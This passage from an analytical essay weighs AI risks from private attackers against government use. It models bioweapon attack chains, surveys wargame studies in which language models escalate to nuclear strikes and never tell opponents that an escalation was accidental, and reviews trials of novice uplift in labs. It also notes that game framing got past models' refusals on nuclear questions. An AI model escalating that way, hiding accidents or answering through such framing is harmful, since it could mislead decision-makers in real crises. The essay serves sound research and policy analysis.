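Over ten steps, the strong actors have about 60 times as many successes as the weak, but over five, the weak have four times as many as the strong. The lead changes when the number of steps falls from seven to six. Over seven steps, the strong have 4.8 successes and the weak have 2.2, while over six, the strong have 5.3 and the weak have 7.3.

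AI might shorten the chain by doing a step for the attacker, or it might raise the chance of passing each step. In the last row, it only raises the chance per step, from 0.3 to 0.5, which over ten steps gives the weak actors about 165 times as many successes. They would have as many successes as the strong actors at a chance of about 0.45 per step.

It doesn't follow that weak actors are the main danger today. Cassidy Nelson helped develop the model, but she also co-wrote the TIME essay criticizing AI companies for worrying too much about lone attackers.

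### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that all 10,010 actors try. If only one in a thousand of the weak actors wants to try, there would be ten attempts and about 0.01 expected successes, even with AI's help. Most governments don't want to try either, but if one of the ten strong actors did, it would add 0.35 expected successes. GovAI's study of lone attackers treats the number of willing people as a separate quantity, one of six it uses to estimate deaths.

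The steps in the example are also equally hard, unlike real ones. When Sandberg and Nelson let the difficulty vary, they found that the hardest step was the main limit on an actor. For example, a weak actor might pass one of the ten steps only once in 10,000 tries, and a strong actor once in ten. If AI gives the weak actors a 0.5 chance of passing each of the other nine steps, they can expect about 0.002 successes between them, against 0.39 for the strong actors. Even if AI made the other nine steps certain, the 10,000 weak actors could expect only one success between them.

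Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that developing any new biological agent that could cause a global catastrophe involves a step tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. He thinks AI would not help much with this step, because it requires missing real-world data that reasoning cannot replace. He concludes that only a well-resourced actor who intends harm could succeed, so governments should look for large, visible programmes instead of trying to control many small users.

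If Montague is right, most of the fear of lone attackers is misplaced, at least for the very worst outcomes. But he acknowledges that his case is theoretical because the empirical data don't exist. It is also about novel agents with global effects, so it might not cover a catastrophe such as an outbreak that killed a million people before the world contained it.

The example treats all the weak actors as identical, so it leaves out people of intermediate ability. If a hundred of the 10,000 had a 0.6 chance of succeeding at each step, they alone could expect 0.6 successes without AI, ten times as many as the other 9,900 combined. In CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that the most significant new risks of biological attack come largely from people of roughly this kind. She names knowledgeable scientists with questionable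 motives, proxies backed by hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters. A disgruntled scientist has far less money than a government but far more skill than the average chatbot user. A proxy's use of AI on a state's orders counts as government use, even if the proxy looks like any other terrorist.

The comparison also depends on severity. If each success by a strong actor killed 10 million people and each success by a weak one killed 100,000, the last row of the table would give about 35 million expected deaths from strong actors and 1 million from weak ones, although the weak actors would succeed almost three times as often. The difference in deaths per success might vanish with a contagious pathogen, because the number of deaths depends more on how the disease spreads than on who released it. But stronger actors may be able to make a worse pathogen.

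A January 2026 paper from the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes diffusion, where dangerous abilities reach more people, from amplification, where AI raises the limit on what sophisticated actors can do. It associates amplification with specialised biological design tools. In the example, perfect success at every step would only take the strong actors from 3.5 successes to 10, but the severity of each success could increase much more. The Belfer Center treats lower barriers for inexperienced actors as the most immediate misuse risk, and AI-assisted pathogen design as the long-term threat with the highest consequences. Weak actors may therefore benefit first while strong actors end up more dangerous, which makes it hard to give a single ranking.

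### How a private attack could start a war

A private group could cause a million deaths without having a weapon that powerful if it got a government to use one. Cold War strategists worried about such catalytic conflicts.

A country attacked by a private group might wrongly blame another government. After an unexplained outbreak or a large cyberattack, investigators may need months to find the source, and sometimes they never agree on one (the origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute). Political leaders may feel that they have only days to respond. If they already suspect a rival, a little false evidence could be enough to persuade them, and AI makes convincing fake messages, recordings and documents cheaper to produce. Even a small attack could therefore lead to a much larger conflict if the victim retaliates against the wrong country.

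In 1914 a handful of young men assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the crisis they set off became a world war. They weren't purely private actors, since Serbian officers had helped arm them, but the Serbian government does not seem to have wanted a war. More often, governments in such crises step back from war. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India blamed Pakistan, and the two nuclear-armed countries sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to the border but did not go to war.

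A private attack might also disable a country's warning or command systems. As with a state's intrusion, leaders could mistake the failure for the start of a disarming strike, since an enemy planning one would want to disable their radars and satellites first. The hackers could create this risk without launching a weapon or even understanding what they had broken.

This attack would be difficult for an amateur. Armed forces try to keep their most important networks separate from the internet, and they can check one kind of sensor against another. The failure would also have to come when an enemy attack seemed plausible. State hackers are therefore more likely culprits than a lone extremist. But AI could narrow the gap between them faster in cyberattacks than in biology, because a cyberattacker can do most of the work on a computer.

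Catalytic conflict, in which a third party provokes a war between states, makes the two dangers hard to separate. A forged message can start a war only if officials believe it, and they may ask a model to help them judge it. Depending on its quality, the model could expose the forgery or wrongly classify it as authentic. Slower decisions and independent checks inside governments would therefore also protect against private attackers, even without restricting terrorists' access to models.

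### Hands-on skill

Sceptics often reply that information isn't the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. *AI Biorisk* argues that advocates of AI regulation often fail to explain how AI itself would suddenly let untrained people make a novel weapon. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni mocks the "usual mantra" that everyone will die of a home-made virus because nobody governs AI.

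The Belfer Center argues that models can help people search the literature, reason through procedures and troubleshoot, which partly replaces knowledge that used to take decades of experience. This is plausible, but beginners can get good advice about a failed experiment only if they notice the failure and describe it properly. A laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found signs that they helped with particular tasks, but no significant effect on whether participants completed the whole sequence.

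The objection is strongest for complete novices. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality already has most of the practical skill and may need only the part that a model can supply. Such people are far fewer than novices, but as the example of the hundred better-skilled actors showed, a small group can account for most of the risk. GovAI considers an epidemic caused by a lone attacker very unlikely because of technical barriers, but that judgement is about the present and could change as models improve.

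*AI Biorisk* also argues that AI is the wrong place to intervene. In the chain model, a physical step that stays hard for everyone, such as obtaining scarce materials, limits weak actors however good their AI models are. Rules for AI might still help by keeping other steps hard too. But someone who believes private misuse is the larger danger can still think that restricting open-weight models is a poor way to reduce it.

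### Defenders with the same models

Defenders also get better models, and most people would rather prevent a pandemic than cause one. Researchers can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, detect outbreaks sooner and design treatments. Montague points out that advances in biotechnology also help defenders in the later steps of the chain.

This objection is strong in cybersecurity. Defenders can test their own systems in advance, and a software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days. But hospitals and water utilities are often slow to install fixes, so they may remain vulnerable even when one is available.

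AI's speed helps defenders less in biology. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time. An AI system that cut the design work to an hour would have saved a few days. Faster trials and factories kept ready would save much more, but they require money and political decisions as well as better models.

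A provider that hosts its model can give defenders a head start by admitting them first, but if it publishes the weights, everyone gets the model on the same day. Simultaneous access favours attackers if defences take a long time to build, as they probably do in biology.

### The few who want mass death

Very few people want to kill millions. Most terrorists have political aims that an attack on that scale would ruin, and many people who say they hate humanity never act on it. If almost nobody is willing to carry out such an attack, it is less frightening that many people could.

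Bostrom argues that although almost nobody would want to cause mass destruction, a large enough population will include a few people who would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that wider access makes it more likely that someone who wants to kill everyone will be able to build such a weapon. The critique *Exaggerating the risks* quotes him on this but disputes his estimates of biological risk.

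Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, go further and say that halving the apocalyptic residual wouldn't halve the risk in a world of easy nuclear bombs, because in many cases one person would be enough. That is correct if success is easy. With $m$ willing attackers who each succeed with chance $q$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If each attacker's chance of success, $q$, is 0.5, cutting the number of attackers from ten to five only lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 99.9% to 97%. If $q$ is 0.001, the same cut halves the chance, from 1% to 0.5%. Reducing the number of people who want mass death therefore helps a great deal when attacks are hard, but hardly at all when they are easy. Bostrom's argument describes a world where attacks are easy. Whether AI is moving us there depends on how much it raises $q$, which we can't learn from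 a thought experiment.

If attacks became that easy, preventing them would require near-perfect policing. Bostrom and van der Merwe describe a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and they admit that better means of social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion. Even building the system in advance and leaving it switched off would create what they call "turnkey totalitarianism". Surveillance meant to prevent private misuse could thus make government repression more likely, so it is justified only if the private danger is much larger.

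Some who consider private misuse the larger danger suggest that policymakers begin with narrower measures, such as stronger oversight of biological research and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. These would keep some steps in making a biological weapon difficult without requiring governments to watch everyone.

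## Experiments with models and people in simulated crises

The added risk of war from government use of AI depends partly on how often models would give leaders dangerous advice and how often leaders would act on it. Nobody can measure either in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have let models run fictional countries and have separately tested how people use a machine's advice in simple military tasks.

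In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, but the comparison with experts is still valuable because the later simulations don't have one.

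### How far the models went

A much more elaborate simulation followed in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assesses the situation and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a signal to announce and an action to take. The two can differ, so a model can bluff. Both sides move at the same time, picking from 30 options that run from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Once a side reaches the nuclear options, each move carries a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes it one to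 three steps higher. Only that side learns that it was an accident.

Payne's percentages work out to the following counts, out of 14 appearances per model (a game against itself counts as two).

| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
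| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale. Payne describes this as nuclear use, which is slightly too strong. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike, so the 95% includes any game in which a model only made that threat. He reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

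All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which Payne told the models to expect an enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, after choosing smaller nuclear strikes in one game and a final warning in the other.

The rules of the game probably explain much of this. Territory goes to whichever side takes the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A threat against cities has little effect on territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon, so each side has a reason to use one. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn, and civilian deaths don't affect the score. The models weren't given the numbers behind the options, but they were given the results of each turn, so they could learn that escalation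 gained territory.

### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in only one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight of its appearances in deadline games. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight deadline games.

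That is a small sample, but the change in nuclear behaviour is too large to put down to luck. If deadlines made no difference, nine crossings in 14 appearances would split as unevenly as one in six and eight in eight only about 0.3% of the time. (This treats the appearances as independent, which the two from GPT-5.2's game against itself are not.)

It is less clear that the deadline was the cause. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines from the scenarios they came with, which were also more frightening than the open-ended games about alliances and rising powers. In one, he told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, he told them to consider all options because the alternative was national annihilation. But he also notes that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario,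 when he didn't enforce the deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered too.

A game also differs from a real crisis in that nobody can retaliate after the deadline. In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 reasoned on the final turn that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It launched a limited strike and won.

No model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involve giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, made up about 7% of choices. When models de-escalated, they used less violence but didn't offer the other side anything. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

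A simpler explanation is that Payne's game discouraged concessions. Its scenarios included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to take advantage, and under his scoring a concession usually meant losing territory. Players also had no way to trade concessions. Kennedy helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, but none of the game's 30 options resembles that. Models in hopeless positions never tried even a symbolic gesture, which is still striking, but we can't tell whether people would have, because none played the same game.

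The accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, may be more relevant to real crises. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. If staff on both sides of a crisis relied on models that reasoned like this, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack while the other saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Nuclear escalation also tended not to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes.

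### Asking the same question again

Payne describes the models as if they had personalities, calling Claude a "calculating hawk", Gemini a "madman" and GPT-5.2 a Jekyll and Hyde. But he ran 21 games across seven scenarios, which allowed almost no repeats, so he couldn't check whether a model would play the same game the same way twice.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. A team from CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control, preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and sometimes adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about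 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The nuclear option's share of answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

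A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. A setting with less randomness would make the answers more uniform, but not necessarily better.

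This instability makes it hard to say what a model is like. Imagine two models that each choose a nuclear option 20% of the time. The first always does so in the same fifth of the scenarios and never in the others. The second has a 20% chance of doing so in every scenario. Their overall rates are identical, but the first gives the same kind of answer five times out of five in every scenario, while the second does so in only 33% of them:

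$$0.8^5 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.33$$

If a model consistently chooses nuclear use in certain scenarios, a researcher could work out what those scenarios have in common. But an account of a model's hawkish reasoning in one game describes only that run if its answers to the same prompt vary by chance. DeepSeek seems to fit this second pattern closely, since 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run.

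The danger from this instability depends on who is asking. If an officer asked the second model five times and took the majority answer, the chance of nuclear advice would fall from 20% to about 6%. But an officer who already wanted to threaten nuclear use could ask five times and would have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer that supported him.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts, but consistency did not guarantee restraint. It chose not to escalate more often than any other model (58%), yet it also had the highest rate of nuclear use (1.9%).

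Restraint in one area also didn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. This may be partly because the models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few prompts with "None of the above" added, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

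The country being advised affected the model's recommendations more than the added pressure did. The average rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. An American analyst, however, is more likely to ask what North Korea will do than what it should do. If models also expect North Korea to make nuclear threats, they could make an ambiguous move look worse than it is. This is a guess, because the benchmark doesn't cover predictions.

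### Changing only the language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied only the language of the prompt. In the scenario, a model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over an invented resource. Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons, while Beta has none and cannot retaliate. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect victory, but it doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Launching therefore guarantees victory with no penalty within the game.

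Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, in scenarios where Alpha was losing badly, tied or far ahead, and ran each combination 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which each of four models launched, with the English results first and the Japanese results second.

| Model | Alpha losing | Alpha tied | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
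| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Switching from English to Japanese made a big difference only for models that sometimes chose not to launch in English. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Other languages could make a model more aggressive. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of the English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

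Touchent tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning mattered by giving Claude Sonnet an English prompt and telling it to reason in either English or Japanese, in a scenario where Alpha was far ahead. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. He suggests that Japanese text carries different associations with nuclear weapons. In Japanese, the model often brought up moral costs and civilian lives unprompted, but the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once across 8,646 reasoning texts from all the models.

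Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs when given no instruction about how to reason, and in 93% when told to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already. This instruction contained no information about the crisis, yet it changed the outcome more than switching the whole prompt to Japanese did. Claude produced the translations, so small differences in wording may account for part of the language effect, although Gemini showed it too.

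GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 simulations, which makes it possible to compare the tests.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against a nuclear rival | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Shorter game, often with the state's survival at stake | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
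| Touchent | Last move against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs |

Payne's counts include threats to destroy cities. GPT-5.2 has no single rate of recommending nuclear war, because the rate depends on the question asked. Each of these figures therefore mostly reflects the test rather than the model.

### The people who read the advice

Militaries relied on machines in nuclear crises long before language models. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that early-warning systems depend heavily on automation to alert operators to possible missiles. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged such an alert to be false. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, worry that the next person in his position might trust the machine.

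People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's output when they should trust it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, by one account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. In 2003, by contrast, operators tended to leave Patriot missile batteries on their automatic settings, and errors by the batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Training people to distrust machines would help prevent accidents like those involving the Patriots but make accidents like the Vincennes shootdown more likely.

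In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it among 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

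If this pattern holds for military staff, a short introductory course might be worse than none, because it could turn sceptics into overconfident users. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to learn about AI. Those who know a lot about it may differ in other ways, so the pattern doesn't show what training would do.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Either result had been plausible, since officers under pressure to act fast might rely on a machine, but cadets also learn about military technology and expect to use it in combat.

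This is some of the best evidence that human review isn't worthless, but it is limited. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those the researchers contacted, and had not yet served as officers. Their academy had just spent a year on the theme of humans and machines in war. They answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, without enemy fire or pressure from a commander to respond. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference.

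Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as subjects partly because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not people in the White House. That is sensible, but it also means we can learn little from the results about how a president would respond to a summary of an opponent's intentions. Somebody will eventually find out whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, but nobody may ever learn whether an adversary was bluffing. A language model can also explain its advice at length and answer objections, which could make that advice easier to check or harder to resist.

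Better models may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a wary reviewer catches 80% of its errors, so errors get through in 2% of cases. If a newer model is wrong only 3% of the time, but the reviewer checks it less carefully as a result and catches only 10% of its errors, errors get through in 2.7% of cases, and the system as a whole is less reliable than before.

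### Threats that a machine would carry out

People can trust a machine too much by mistake, but a government could also hand control to one on purpose to make its threats more believable. A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader who made it can always back down. If the leader has set up a system that launches automatically, the opponent can no longer count on the leader backing down.

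Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether an aggressive state could exploit automated threats. It might seize a neighbour's territory and announce that its automated system would respond to any attempt to take it back. Payne, who discusses their survey experiments, writes that the results suggest automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

A more credible threat can increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that opponents defy an ordinary nuclear threat 30% of the time, and that a leader whose threat fails carries it out 20% of the time. The chance of nuclear war is then 6%. If automating the threat halves the rate of defiance to 15% but the machine always carries the threat out, the chance rises to 15%. In this example, automation reduces the risk only if the rate of defiance falls below 6%.

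Errors are a further risk. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. A mistaken nuclear launch could not be reversed the way a fall in share prices can. They also warn that somebody could hack an automated nuclear system.

Like missile guidance, an automated launch doesn't depend on frontier models, since a few sensors and a simple rule would be enough. A state could prevent this danger by promising to keep humans in control and keeping that promise.

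### From a simulated answer to a real decision

No state is known to let a model decide on nuclear use, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep humans in control of that decision. A model's advice can therefore matter only if it changes what people do. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe in a crisis that would otherwise have ended safely, written earlier as $a$, is then roughly

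$$a = u \times c \times w$$

where $u$ is the chance that a model gives wrongly escalatory advice at an important moment, $c$ is the chance that this advice changes the leader's decision, and $w$ is the chance that the changed decision ends in catastrophe. If $u$ is 20% and the other two are 1% each, $a$ is 1 in 50,000. If $c$ is 20% instead, it is 1 in 2,500.

The simulations provide some evidence about $u$, but in settings clearly different from a real command post. The surveys provide evidence about $c$, but only for identifying aircraft. Neither measures $w$. A headline such as "models use nuclear weapons in 95% of games" concerns only $u$, the first of the three factors, so it is hard to estimate deaths from it.

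The game framing is a serious problem even for $u$. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked about nuclear use directly. People who destroy cities in a strategy game aren't revealing how they would govern, and the same may be true of models. But an official could use the same framing to get an answer, so the refusals wouldn't protect against a determined user.

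None of the three simulations from 2026 compares a model with and without its usual restrictions, and this gap matters more for the comparison between government use and private misuse. The simulations tested public models, while a military version might refuse less, have different instructions and draw on classified documents. The results are reasons to be careful with any model's advice in a crisis, but they can't show that an unrestricted model would be more dangerous than an ordinary one.

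A better experiment would test people and models together. Teams of officials or officers would work through a simulated crisis, and researchers would randomly assign each team no adviser, a human analyst, or an AI system set up as a government would use it. Some of the AI systems would have their normal restrictions and others would not. The warning of an attack would be false in some crises and real in others, because a fair test has to count the disasters that AI prevents as well as those it causes.

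The teams would need the options that real leaders have, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or making a private offer. The researchers would vary the deadline without changing the stakes, and they would ask the AI system each question several times to see how much its advice varied. Jensen and colleagues call for parts of this design, including expert answers to their own scenarios, longer open-ended exercises and tests of complete systems instead of models alone.

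The main obstacle is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of teams that threaten nuclear use, researchers would need more than 400 teams with AI and the same number without it. At five people per team, that is over 4,000 officials. Researchers would need far fewer people if they planted an error in the AI's advice and counted how many teams noticed. If 80% of teams caught it under one set of rules and 50% under another, about 40 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

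## Experiments on how much models help an attacker

Researchers can measure how much a model helps an attacker more directly than they can measure how its advice affects a president. They give a model to some novices and not to others, set everyone the same task and count how many finish. Because they can't ask anyone to make a real weapon, they use harmless substitute tasks, written plans or exam questions. Depending on the test, models have either made no detectable difference to novices' performance or made novices about four times as accurate.

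### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest evidence about novices comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use frontier models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

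The participants learned laboratory safety and how to use a chatbot, but nothing about the tasks, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions, so they refused less and were in that sense close to unrestricted.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

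The models did seem to help with parts of the work. At keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the whole trial, the group with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from slightly lowering the chance of success to more than doubling it.

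### What the trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, who forecast rates of 12% and 27%. Participants in both arms of the trial did far worse than that. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what complete novices could do, but with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

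Even a small effect per task could matter in an attack with many steps, because the effects multiply. If a model multiplied the chance of passing each of ten independent tasks by 1.4, passing all ten would be about 29 times as likely. Using the bottom of the interval, passing all ten would be about 20 times less likely, and using the top, about 15,000 times more likely (if the tasks were hard enough to leave that much room for improvement). The estimate is therefore almost useless for predicting the effect on a long chain of tasks. The trial showed no sign of such multiplication. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.3, slightly lower than for a typical single task.

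The models tested are also out of date. In an essay published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors calls for a new trial every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run one, not the cost (GovAI, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*). Medicine has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial of a language model tested a model released 21 months earlier.

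No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have reported results yet. The AI developer Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The result seemed to confirm that laboratory work depends on practical skills that a chatbot can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. A closer look at one task suggests that the models' mistakes also contributed to the result.

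In that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, decide how to join them, and then join them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so most of the failures seemed to happen during the laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did, about twice the rate implied by the original count (12 of 56, or 21%).

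This explanation is the more worrying one, because a better model can correct bad advice but can't make up for poor lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, but they didn't test whether novices would succeed with the better answers. Most of the 29 people with a workable design still failed at the lab work, and producing the virus would have been a further step.

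### Why computer tests are more alarming

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the trial's results, reported a much larger effect. Novices answered hard biology questions or did programming tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also taken four of the tests without models, and the novices with models beat them on three.

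The multiplier makes the novices seem better than they were. The critique *Novice Uplift?* gives the average scores as 5% without models and 17% with them. The second score is only 3.4 times the first, so the published multiplier probably comes from a statistical model. The study was also fairly small, with just ten people answering the written and multiple-choice questions.

People using a model often do worse than the model does alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about failed experiments, experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, but recent models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice may leave out an important detail, or reject a correct answer for a wrong one that sounds better. If so, novices could gain a lot from models that ask better questions, even if the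 models' knowledge of biology did not improve.

Test questions also leave the model less to do than real work would, because an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out what doesn't matter. *LABBench2* (2026) made an older set of biology tests more realistic, for instance by making models find the relevant files and write their own answers, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a similar reason for a new benchmark, which is that tests built from the charts in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday laboratory work.

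Beating experts on a virology test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a coding model from Meta roughly matched human experts on two virology tests and did no better than other open-source models. A model built for programming is unlikely to be as useful as a virologist in a laboratory, so the tests probably leave out much of what a virologist does.

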